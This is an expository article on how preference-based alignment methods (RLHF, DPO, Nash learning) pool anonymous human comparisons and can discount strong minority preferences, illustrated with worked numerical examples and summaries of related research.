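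A group that makes up 5% of users can change the overall win rate by at most five points, and only if all its members switch from always choosing the new assistant to never choosing it. In this case they were already rejecting it 88% of the time, so they could lower the overall win rate by at most 0.6 points. Calculating the win rate within the group would reveal that its members are unhappy, since it falls from 12% to almost zero. But it would be almost zero whether they had lost 10 or 500, so it doesn't measure the size of their loss.

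### Would another link function help?

How much intensity survives depends on the curve that links utility to choice. In the two-group example, with 70% gaining 1 and 30% losing M, four possible curves give these results:

| How people choose | Share choosing the second answer, M = 3 | Same, M = 10 | Size of minority needed to defeat it, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 50% plus 5 points per unit of utility | 49.0% | 38.5% | 9.1% |
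| Logistic | 52.6% | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Probit, with the same slope at zero | 52.3% | 51.4% | 31.9% |
| Hard threshold: always pick the better one | 70.0% | 70.0% | 50% |

The linear link recovers the average utility gap exactly, because averaging people's choice probabilities gives the same result as applying the link to their average gap. At M = 3 the pooled share is 49%. The probability changes by five percentage points per unit of utility, so one point below 50% corresponds to −0.2, the true average. But probabilities must stay between 0 and 100%, so a linear link works only over a limited range of gaps. With this slope the range ends at a gap of 10, and someone who gains 1 picks the better answer only 55% of the time.

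The probit link, which comes from normally distributed errors, is close to the logistic in the middle and flattens faster at the ends. At a gap of 5, a logistic chooser picks the option they like less about once in 150 comparisons, and a probit chooser about once in 1,150. The hard threshold keeps only the direction of each preference, so only the number of people on each side matters. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting has a similar effect, even when the individual choices were noisy.

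An S-shaped curve can appear even if nobody makes errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider people who compare each response with many alternatives and always pick the one that is better for them. Each person then contributes to a response's score (its Borda count) the share of alternatives it beats for them. If the person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, that share follows an S-shaped curve as the response gets better for them, and it can't exceed 100% however much they love the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that fitting a model directly to utilities by least squares would recover the average, but this requires people to report how good each response is for them on a scale that means the same for everybody.

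The link that matters is the one by which people actually choose, so a developer can't solve the problem by fitting a different function in place of the logistic. With two answers, every increasing and symmetric link gives the higher score to whichever answer got more than half the choices. The same holds for more flexible models. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) extends DPO by leaving the link function unspecified. Imai and colleagues keep the logistic but let β follow a distribution, because they worry that with a single fixed β, common but weak preferences outweigh rare but strong ones. Either change may describe a large dataset better, but on an isolated pair where 52.6% of choices favour the second answer, both models would still rank that answer higher.

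### The effect of noisier choices

The steepness of the curve also affects which response wins. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that binary choices reveal only the utility gap divided by the amount of noise. Changing the noise for one person rescales the gaps without changing the order of the responses, but for a mixed population it can change the order.

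Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses.

| | Utility, group A | Utility, group B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A higher temperature, which is 1/β, means noisier choices. At temperature 1, response 1 beats the other two 53.6% of the time on average and response 2 beats them 51.1% of the time, so DPO ranks response 1 first. At temperature 2, the figures are 52.0% and 53.4%, and DPO ranks response 2 first. The ranking changes even though everyone's utilities stay the same. At the lower temperature, group B's large gains from response 2 fall on the flat part of the curve, and at the higher one their size has more effect on the win rate.

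So the noisier choices give the ranking that agrees with average utility. The same happens in the two-group example with M = 3. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share choosing the second answer from 52.6% to 49.0%, and the learned reward correctly turns negative. When β is small, all the gaps fall near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. But every result also moves closer to 50%, so the developer needs many more comparisons to tell which answer is ahead.

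Choosing annotators for their consistency is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it also raises β, which brings the result closer to a head count.

Noise helps the minority only if the majority is noisy too. If M = 10 and everyone chooses with β = 0.1, the second answer gets 44.8% of the choices and loses, as it should. If only the people who hate it choose that carelessly, perhaps because they are tired or rushed, it gets 59.2%, more than if they had chosen carefully.

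### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the anonymous data and changes only the fitting procedure. Ordinary fitting chooses scores that match the choice probabilities as closely as possible. Their sign estimator instead chooses scores that put the chosen response ahead, by any margin, in as many comparisons as possible, which in effect means matching the majority's preference on every pair as far as possible.

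This recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation of any size is as common in one direction as in the other. If two responses have the same average utility, then for everyone who prefers the first by some amount, someone else prefers the second by the same amount. Because the logistic curve is also symmetric, their probabilities of choosing the first response average to 50%, and so does the pooled share. If the first response's average utility then rises while the deviations stay the same, everyone becomes more likely to choose it, and its share rises above 50%. The response with the higher average utility therefore always gets the majority of choices.

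Economists often assume symmetric preferences of this kind, for example by letting tastes follow a normal distribution. Ordinary fitting can go wrong even then, as the example with detail and humour shows. The two halves deviate from the average by equal and opposite amounts, but ordinary fitting still gives humour a nonzero value when its average value is zero. With enough data, the sign estimator would value humour at zero.

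The researchers tested it on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a language model prompted with a summary of one real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another across 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a list of tastes to each twin, treated the average of those lists as the truth, and checked how close each method came to that average using only pooled choices.

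| | Ordinary fitting | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between learned and true average tastes | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs on which the learned and true averages disagree | 12% | 8% |

An angle of 90° would mean that the learned tastes were unrelated to the true ones, so 41° is a real improvement but still far from an accurate match. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between the twins. With the variance of the twins' tastes multiplied by 12, disagreement was 18% for ordinary fitting and 11% for the sign estimator.

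Finding the method's best scores exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers approximate the count of correct comparisons with a smooth curve that they steepen during training. The guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

For a badly failed minority, the symmetry assumption is a bigger problem than the cost. In the two-group example with M = 3, the average is −0.2. The 70% are 1.2 above it and the 30% are 2.8 below it, so the distribution is not symmetric. Because 52.6% of choices favour the second answer, the sign estimator ranks it first, just as ordinary fitting does. The same happens at M = 10, where the figure is 51.2%. Symmetry would require a group that loves the second answer as much as the 30% hate it, and a small, intensely unhappy group usually has no such counterpart.

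The twins are a mild test in this respect because two randomly chosen twins differed by only about 10 percentage points, on average, in how likely they were to prefer a response, and the responses were ordinary helpful ones. The researchers didn't impose symmetry on the twins, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. But we can infer little from the results about a population in which 5% of people lose ten times what the others gain.

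### The case for discounting strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who invented the grant example, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Discounting strong preferences has looked like a defect so far because, in each example, the people who held them had a good claim.

Suppose an answer is worth +1 to 999 people in a thousand, and the remaining person hates it so much that it is worth −2,000 to them. The average utility is about −1, so a developer who maximized average utility would withdraw the answer from everybody. That person could be a fanatic who can't bear an accurate answer about another religion. Under pairwise comparison, they have one vote in a thousand, however strongly they object.

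If a developer asked people how strongly they felt and weighted them accordingly, everyone would also have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as annotators' choices become free of noise, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. It is then simply a vote on each query, which doesn't count how strongly people feel. With ordinary noise, some room for exaggeration remains. A well-off student who would normally reject the grant answer 73% of the time could exaggerate only up to rejecting it every time.

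The same paper proves that this protection can greatly reduce average utility. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by what a method delivers, and it has no upper limit for the lottery that picks one annotator and does what that person wants. The worst case is the one in this section, where a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority leans weakly the other way.

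Wojtowicz and colleagues then looked for that pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and did not generally find it. In all four datasets, the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable average utility. This is somewhat reassuring, but they inferred each person's utilities from that person's own choices, and it is hard to tell a strong preference from an extreme one that way. The participants were also judging cases set by researchers, and few of them had as much at stake as a student who needs the grant.

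In the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, pooled RLHF and the policy that maximized average utility each left some people worse off than choosing between responses at random would have. A policy that accounted for the full strength of everyone's preferences would therefore still serve some people badly, though not always the same people.

The discount depends only on the size of the utility gap. Suppose a low-income student loses 10 because an answer leaves out the grant, and a fanatic loses 10 because an answer is fair to somebody else. Both objections get the same discount. To protect only the student, a developer has to know why each person objects, and a pairwise choice doesn't record the reason.

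## Which responses does a single reward model favour when people disagree?

When people disagree about three or more responses, the fitted scores are a compromise among their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this compromise ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives in the data.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The fit is at its best when no small change to any response's score would improve it, and this happens when

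Borda count of y = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side comes from people's choices. The right side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y, and it rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. The equation means that the fit matches each response's overall win rate, but it may mispredict the win rate against a particular rival. Ernst Zermelo had already derived the equation in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

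The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs, and a score for each response that can be adjusted independently of the others. Real reward models don't meet the last condition, because one set of parameters produces all the scores, so training may not reproduce the Borda count's ranking. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the Borda count always ranks it higher. But Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even a unanimous preference, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may get that pair wrong.

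### When does the ranking match average utility?

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility. The two rankings agree if people's deviations from each response's average utility are independent from one response to the next, follow the same distribution for every response, and meet a mild technical requirement. This condition is plausible when people disagree mostly through random error or small differences in taste. It fails when one response divides people much more than another does, as in the grant example, where only the answer that mentions the grant divides the students.

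One might expect the rankings to agree whenever the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility, but the same paper proves that they can differ even if this holds for every pair. Suppose that people always pick the answer that is better for them, and that there are two groups and three answers:

| | Utility for 55% of people | Utility for the other 45% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
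| Answer A | 3 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 | 1.45 |
| Answer C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

Response A wins 55% of its comparisons against each of B and C, and it has the highest average utility. But everyone prefers B to C, so if annotators compare all pairs equally often, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 55%. The fitted score for B is about 0.5 higher than for A.

Nobody has C as a favourite. Yet if the developer removed C from the data, A would come first.

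### How the alternatives decide the winner

Shirali and colleagues use the two groups and three responses from the temperature example, where response 2 has the highest average utility. With β = 1, response 2 narrowly beats response 1, winning 50.2% of the choices. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57.5% and response 2 wins 52.0%, so every comparison with response 3 helps response 1 more than response 2.

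Suppose response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally. Response 2 then has the highest Borda count. If the share of response 3 rises to 4%, response 1 moves ahead, although response 2 still has the highest average utility and nobody's utilities have changed. More data wouldn't fix this, because the Borda count depends on how often each response is sampled.

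The two leading responses are almost tied near the switch, at a share of about 3.7%. At 2%, their Borda counts differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, so sampling noise would determine their order in a dataset of realistic size. The effect grows as response 3 becomes more common. When all three responses are equally common, response 1 leads by 1.7 percentage points, counting a response sampled against itself as a tie.

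Developers rarely choose these shares on purpose. Language models generate most of the responses and tend to express the same answer in many slightly different ways. If a model writes ten paraphrases of one answer and one version of another, the first answer counts as ten alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each response less weight the more near-copies it has. To use it, the developer must decide how to measure the similarity of two responses, and that choice also affects the scores.

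Another example from Shirali and colleagues concerns the length of summaries. There are three equally large groups:

| | Group that wants long summaries | Group that wants short summaries | Group that mildly prefers medium | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. They win 50.3% of comparisons with short summaries because two groups prefer medium by 1 and only one group prefers short by 3. The logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows, so the third group's stronger preference doesn't outweigh the other two. Medium summaries beat long ones for the same reason. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

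This is less clearly a bad result. A long summary for everyone would be worth nothing to two of the three groups, whereas a medium summary would be worth something to all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise to which no subgroup strongly objects, and the summaries fit that description. The grant example doesn't, because a small group's strong objection hardly lowers a response's average win rate, so the Borda count can favour a response that is broadly acceptable but very bad for a few people.

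Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as responses, and the Borda count's top-ranked answer was only the second or third choice of each political group. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared changed the winner. The researchers inferred the utilities from the survey answers with a choice model and selected this question from many, so the example shows that the problem can arise with realistic opinions but not how common it is.

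### How much average utility does this cost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the loss in average utility by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers. Their bounds describe the worst case over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1, so β describes how reliably a person can tell the best possible response from the worst. Someone who picks the worst over the best 1% of the time has a β of about 4.6.

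| | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between order β and order β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

At β = 4.6 and with no limit on distance, their formulas give RLHF a worst-case distortion between about 3.1 and 5.5. This means RLHF always achieves at least 18% of the best possible average utility, but in some population it achieves no more than 32%. Nash learning has a distortion of at most 2.34, which guarantees at least 43%. When there are many possible responses, no method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee more.

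The bounds without a distance limit also apply to leaderboards such as Arena, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes between chatbots. The top-ranked chatbot could therefore have much lower average utility than one ranked below it. Gölz and colleagues add that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and they prove that RLHF's distortion can grow without limit under some ways of choosing pairs. These results describe what could happen and don't establish that Arena's current leader is a poor choice.

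### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of reducing people's choices to one score per response. Each policy produces a response to the same prompt, and the one whose response people prefer wins the round. The developer looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, usually by training it against versions of itself.

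If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response. Sometimes no response does, as when a third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds of people prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each response loses to another, so the Nash policy gives each one a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery.

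The guarantee of 2.34 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose that β = 4.6 and that people choose response x over response y at least half the time. A person who gains d from having x instead of y picks x with probability at most 0.5 + 1.15d. A person who loses d picks x with probability at most 0.5 − 0.49d. Since x gets at least half the choices overall, the total loss is at most 1.15/0.49 ≈ 2.34 times the total gain. No one can gain more from x than x is worth to them, so the average utility of y is at most 2.34 times that of x.

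The same argument holds for policies. The Nash policy gets at least half the choices against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, so the bound applies directly. The Borda winner may lose to that policy head to head. The proof for RLHF can link these two only through their results against other responses, so it applies the inequality twice, which squares the factor and gives 5.5.

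Nash learning has the better worst case, but it doesn't do better in every population. In the example with answers A, B and C, it would choose A, which has the highest average utility. If A were worth only 1.1 to the 55% instead of 3, they would still vote for it, but its average utility would fall to 0.605, below B's 1.45. Nash learning would still choose A, while RLHF without a distance limit would choose B.

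### How one person in 2,000 can decide the outcome

The exponential bound for RLHF rests on a construction with three responses and a very small minority. Here is a version with β = 10:

| | Utility for the majority | Utility for 1 person in 2,000 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular answer | 1 | 0 | 0.9995 |
| Passable answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Niche answer | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 |

Suppose the popular answer makes up 99.98% of the responses in the preference data, and the other two 0.01% each. Nearly all the evidence about the passable and niche answers then comes from comparisons with the popular one, which they almost always lose. The majority picks the passable answer over the popular one about 12 times in 100,000, and the niche answer between 4 and 5 times. These choices are so rare that the minority's choices can outweigh them. Minority members pick the niche answer over the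 popular one nearly every time, but the passable answer only half the time, because neither the passable nor the popular answer is useful to them.

Altogether, the niche answer beats the popular one in 5.5 comparisons out of 10,000, and the passable answer beats it in 3.7, so the reward model scores the niche answer above the passable one. If people compared those two directly, 73% would choose the passable answer, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

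So far this does little harm, because the popular answer has by far the highest score. This becomes harmful if the reference policy almost never gives the popular answer and splits its responses evenly between the other two. The limit on distance from the reference policy then keeps the popular answer rare, even if the trained policy becomes many times more likely to give it. But the limit can still allow the policy to switch entirely from the passable answer to the niche one, and RLHF does so because the niche answer has the higher score. Average utility ends up near 0.0005, when the policy could have achieved about 0.1 by giving the passable answer, so the distortion is about 200.

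The loss grows quickly with β because the majority makes fewer mistakes, and an even smaller minority can outweigh those mistakes. With β = 10, about one person in 6,400 is enough if the popular answer is common enough in the data. With β = 20, one in 38 million is enough.

In this case the reward model fails the majority and serves a tiny minority, the reverse of the grant example, so high distortion is not a sign that a method neglects minorities.

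Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct comparison between the passable and niche answers, which the passable answer wins. But with these sampling shares, only one comparison in 50 million is between those two answers. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a real dataset would probably contain no such comparison.

### The mismatch between the data and the reference policy

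The construction needs preference data that often includes an answer the reference policy almost never gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. The first paper had left open what happens when the data and the reference policy match. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the learned scores within a fixed range. In a representative case, they show that distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the preference data and its frequency under the reference policy. In the example above, the passable and niche answers are 5,000 times as common under the reference policy as in the data, and the popular answer is rarer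 there by a far larger factor. When the two distributions are the same, distortion is at most of order β, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users have diverse preferences. For average utility, this convincingly answers the exponential bound. A developer can keep the mismatch small by following the textbook procedure of collecting comparisons between responses from the same model it is about to train. The mismatch is likely to be larger if the developer reuses a public dataset of other models' responses. But even with a perfect match, a distortion of order β can mean losing most of the achievable average utility, and the constant factor matters in practice at realistic values of β.

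### Majority-vote labels

Another defence of RLHF rests on how developers label the data. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why it works well in practice even though the Borda count can fail to rank first a response that beats every other. They prove that this can't happen if each pair of responses has one label, decided by majority vote. Every comparison then counts as a complete win or loss, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by how many rivals they defeat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example with answers A, B and C, A now comes first because it defeats two rivals, while B defeats one and C none.

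Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers take majority votes. Xiao and colleagues also apply their result to data in which a single annotator labels each pair, as OpenAI's contractors mostly did for InstructGPT. The result is much weaker for such data, because it concerns the response that wins in the recorded labels, which may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose three people chosen at random each label one pair among A, B and C. A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, B wins both of its own 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time.

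Majority voting would also have kept the niche answer from winning, because one person in 2,000 almost never changes the majority on a panel of annotators. But it also overrules minorities that have a good claim. When A is worth only 1.1 to the 55%, majority voting still ranks A first, although the other 45% lose far more from it than the 55% gain. Xiao and colleagues themselves propose a criterion for fairness across subgroups and show that RLHF fails it.

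### A low distortion can hide a failed group

All the distortion bounds concern average utility over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee does not extend to subgroups.

Choices depend only on differences in utility, so we can put the grant example on a scale from 0 to 1, with β = 10. The answer without the grant is then worth 0.1 to each well-off student and 0 to each low-income student. The answer with the grant is worth 0 to each well-off student and 1 to each low-income student. Average utility is 0.08 without the grant and 0.20 with it. About 58% of choices still go against the grant, so Nash learning leaves it out, as RLHF does when there is no limit on distance. Low-income students get nothing from this answer, yet the distortion is only 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, half the upper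 limit guaranteed for Nash learning at this β.

Even a perfect distortion of 1 doesn't protect minority groups. Suppose one answer has a utility of 1 for 95% of people and 0 for the other 5%, while another has a utility of 0.9 for everyone. The average utilities are 0.95 and 0.90, so a method with a distortion of 1 must choose the first answer, which is useless to the 5%.

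## Can anonymous comparisons reveal a group that is being failed?

Most of the failures so far came from how a method uses people's choices, so a better method might avoid them. But there are some failures that no method can avoid, because two populations that need different answers can produce exactly the same choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers to one question. A plain answer is worth 0 to everybody, and a divisive answer is worth more to some people and less to others:

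| Value of the divisive answer | Half the people | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Population 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

People always pick the answer that is better for them, so the divisive answer gets half the choices in both populations. That answer is better on average in population 1 and worse in population 2. Any fixed procedure for turning choices into a ranking must return the same ranking for both populations, so it is wrong about one. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of 50% more precise but doesn't help distinguish the populations.

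The problem remains when choices are noisy. In the earlier example, 70% of people gain 1 from an answer and 30% lose 3, and people choose that answer 52.6% of the time. A population in which everybody gains 0.10 would choose it equally often. The records look alike, even though the answer serves 30% of the first population badly and nobody in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to every continuous link function. With at least two responses and two types of user, nobody can learn the ranking by average utility without some information about the annotators.

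### When every comparison is a coin flip

The theorem doesn't say how much average utility is at stake. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang answer that with a population in which every response beats every other exactly half the time. Here it is with β = 5 and utilities between 0 and 1:

| | Utility for 2.5% of people | Utility for the other 97.5% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
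| One special response | 1 | 0 | 0.0247 |
| Every other response | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |

A member of the minority picks the special response over another one 99.3% of the time. A member of the majority, who hardly cares, picks it 48.75% of the time. The size of the minority, w, is set so that its excess over one half cancels the majority's shortfall:

w × (σ(β) − ½) = (1 − w) × (σ(β × 0.01) − ½).

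With β = 5, this gives w = 0.0247, and the special response wins 50% of its comparisons. The other responses also split 50–50 among themselves, because nobody prefers one to another.

If each person contributes one comparison, the whole dataset is a series of fair coin flips. Swapping the special response with any other one would leave the data unchanged, so no method can find it except by luck. With 100 responses, a method finds it one time in 100 and otherwise delivers an average utility of 0.0098, when 0.0247 was available. As the number of responses grows and the majority's preference shrinks, the unavoidable loss approaches a factor of

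(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5. This is the limit that Nash learning reaches and no method can beat. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.08, since noisier choices carry more information about intensity.

The hidden group doesn't have to be tiny. If the majority's mild preference is worth 0.1 instead of 0.01, the minority needed to balance it is 20% of the population, and the loss is still a factor of almost 2.5.

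Checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal the problem either. A single set of scores often can't reproduce the pooled choices of different groups, and the bad fit then hints that people disagree. In this case, though, a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits perfectly. One person in 40 gets nothing from nearly every response, but a developer would naturally read the data as showing that everyone is indifferent.

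Comparisons can hide the minority even when they don't balance exactly. Suppose the minority is 2% of the population. The special response then wins 49.8% of its comparisons, and a developer would conclude that people like it very slightly less than the other responses, even though its average utility is twice as high.

So the developer has to collect more information, and what to collect depends on the question. Knowing that people disagree about a response doesn't tell the developer who is on each side, and knowing both still doesn't show how much the losing side loses.

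### Two choices from the same person

The smallest addition to anonymous comparisons is a link showing that two of them came from the same person, without a name or any other detail. Suppose each annotator in the coin-flip population compares the special response with two others, making independent errors. A member of the minority almost always picks the special response both times. Across the whole population, annotators pick it both times or neither time in 51.2% of cases, compared with 50% for independent coin flips. It would take about 6,600 people for that excess to reach two standard errors. With the 20% minority, the rate is 62%, and a few dozen people would be enough to detect the excess.

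The excess shows that people differ consistently about this response, but not whether the minority favors it or the alternatives. In a mirror-image population, 2.5% of people get 1 from every response except the special one, and the majority slightly prefers the special one. The win rates are again all 50%, and paired choices again agree 51.2% of the time, but a developer should choose the special response in the original population and avoid it in the mirror image. A third comparison from each person would distinguish the two populations, because the probability of picking the special response all three times is 13.7% in the original and 13.1% in the mirror image. That difference is small, and a developer would have to detect it separately for each response.

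Acting on the discovery of such a group is also awkward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that even when each person makes two or more comparisons, the same lower bound applies to any rule that avoids responses that lose to every other response head to head. Borda count and Nash learning are both such rules. To serve a minority slightly too small to win, a developer would have to use a correlation between votes to justify choosing a response that loses every head-to-head vote.

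Shirali and colleagues use linked choices more modestly, to correct DPO for the way disagreement pulls choice probabilities towards 50%. The size of this effect depends on the variance of people's utility gaps, and they prove that no M-estimator can reliably estimate that variance from anonymous data. (An M-estimator is any method that minimizes an average loss over the records, which covers nearly all practical training.) Linked choices make the estimate possible. The researchers train a model to predict how often one person would make both of two given choices, and use its predictions to calculate how much choice probabilities vary between people. They divide the result by the squared slope of the logistic curve to get the variance of utility gaps, which they use in DPO's formula as a correction.

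The researchers tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle and three equally large types of user, whose favourites were ten steps apart. Ordinary DPO favoured the response in the middle. The corrected version favoured the two responses on either side, where average utility was highest. It favoured them more strongly when the researchers made the correction larger than the theory calls for.

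But the correction won't help a small group that objects strongly. In the earlier example, where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 3, the true average is −0.2 and ordinary training learns +0.10. Given the exact variance of the gaps, 3.36, the corrected formula learns about +0.50, which is further from the truth. It treats the 52.6% share as a clear preference blurred by disagreement, so it strengthens that preference. But the share is above one half only because the losers' objections hardly count. The correction uses the variance, which is the same whether a few people lose a lot or a few people gain a lot.

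### Annotator identities

If every record carries a persistent code for the person who made it, a developer can compare people's choices. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, show how this can expose a minority without anyone specifying beforehand that one exists. They designed their method to combine labels from a crowd whose reliability is unknown. It records each person's choices as +1 or −1, calculates how strongly each pair of people tends to agree, and extracts the main pattern from the resulting table (its leading eigenvector). This gives a positive weight to people who usually agree with the majority, a weight near zero to careless people, and a negative weight to people who consistently choose the opposite.

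The researchers tried this on a simulated hopping robot. Of 15 simulated users, 11 wanted the robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. After each user made 100 comparisons, the two groups' weights fell on either side of a point near zero. With 110 users in the majority and 40 in the minority, a standard clustering method found two groups without the number being set in advance. Combining the labels within each group then recovered the majority's true preferences without error and the minority's with about 1% error.

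This goes further than detecting disagreement, because the developer now knows which records belong to the minority, but it doesn't reveal who those people are. To learn whether the dissenters are low-income students or, say, people who dislike long answers, somebody has to ask them or read the answers they chose.

The data must include every user's judgment of every pair, but most preference datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair. Chhan and colleagues note that few public datasets have both annotator IDs and several labels per pair. All their users were simulated, and each group had a single, simple preference.

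Knowing each person's type in advance allows more. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one representative of every type judges every pair, and they find a way to train a policy on it that leads to the policy with the highest average utility, allowing for the usual penalty. It uses only the pairs on which all the representatives agree. This sounds like the worst possible way to protect a minority, but it works because of the shape of the logistic curve. The odds that everyone picks y over y′, rather than everyone picking y′, are

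e^(β × the sum of everybody's utility gaps),

so the unanimous cases contain the average gap, with strong preferences counted in full.

In a panel of ten with β = 1, seven people might gain 1 from an answer while three lose 3. The gaps add up to −2, so the panel should reject the answer, and when it is unanimous it does so 88% of the time. But it is unanimous only about once in 10,000 comparisons, because unanimity requires several people to choose against their own preference, so nearly all the comparisons go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. With more than three types, any loss function of this kind that trains the policy directly and arrives at the right answer has to discard every pair on which the types disagree.

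In a test with three simulated types who cared only about length, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores as an alternative. This uses all the data but requires training and storing a model for every type, and somebody still has to decide what the types are.

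### Response times

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to recover average utility from anonymous data, even when each person makes only one choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and wanders at random, with a steady drift v towards the better response. The drift equals the utility gap. When the leaning reaches a boundary at +b or −b, the person picks the corresponding response. Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. With them, it also predicts an average decision time of b × tanh(b × v)/v. For β = 1 this gives, in arbitrary units:

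| How much worse the response is for a person | How often that person rejects it | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

The people in the last two rows vote almost identically, but the one with the stronger objection decides three times as fast.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, which is larger for quicker decisions. Multiplying each choice, written as +1 or −1, by its weight gives a number whose expected value is that person's utility gap. Averaging these numbers over everybody gives the average gap, however unevenly the gaps are spread. The curve that flattened strong preferences no longer matters, and the researchers show that distortion falls to 1 with enough data. In the coin-flip population, quick decisions in favour of the special response would reveal that the minority exists.

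The result depends on everyone having the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. The boundary need not be known in advance, because it can be inferred from the fastest responses in the data, but a group of unusually careful people would appear to care less than they do. So would people who read slowly, perhaps because they are working in a second language. An extension of the model allows for reading time, but two long chatbot answers can take minutes to read, which could easily obscure a difference in decision time.

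In the test on real people, 98 participants chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Using response times, the researchers came within about 4° of the participants' true average tastes, compared with 6° or 7° for a Bradley–Terry fit to the choices alone. The improvement is real but small, because the ordinary method was already close. The test also covered only quick decisions, since choices about money take a few seconds at most. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, though the researchers note that recording them would cost almost nothing.

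Response times alone recover the average over everybody, which can hide a failed group. If the developer also knows which group each person belongs to, the same calculation within a group would estimate how much better or worse a response is for that group's members, which a win rate can't do.

### Assuming how groups choose

A developer who can't collect new data may still be able to make assumptions about the data they have. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes two people who rate coffee at different temperatures, one who loves it iced and one who loves it hot. When the researchers pooled the pair's choices and fitted a model that assumed a single person, the model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

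Over large ranges of temperature, the pooled choices looked random because people's strong preferences cancelled out. No single person would be indifferent in that pattern, which was a clue that the choices came from people with different tastes. A model that assumed two people, each following the Bradley–Terry rule, separated their tastes without knowing who had made which choice.

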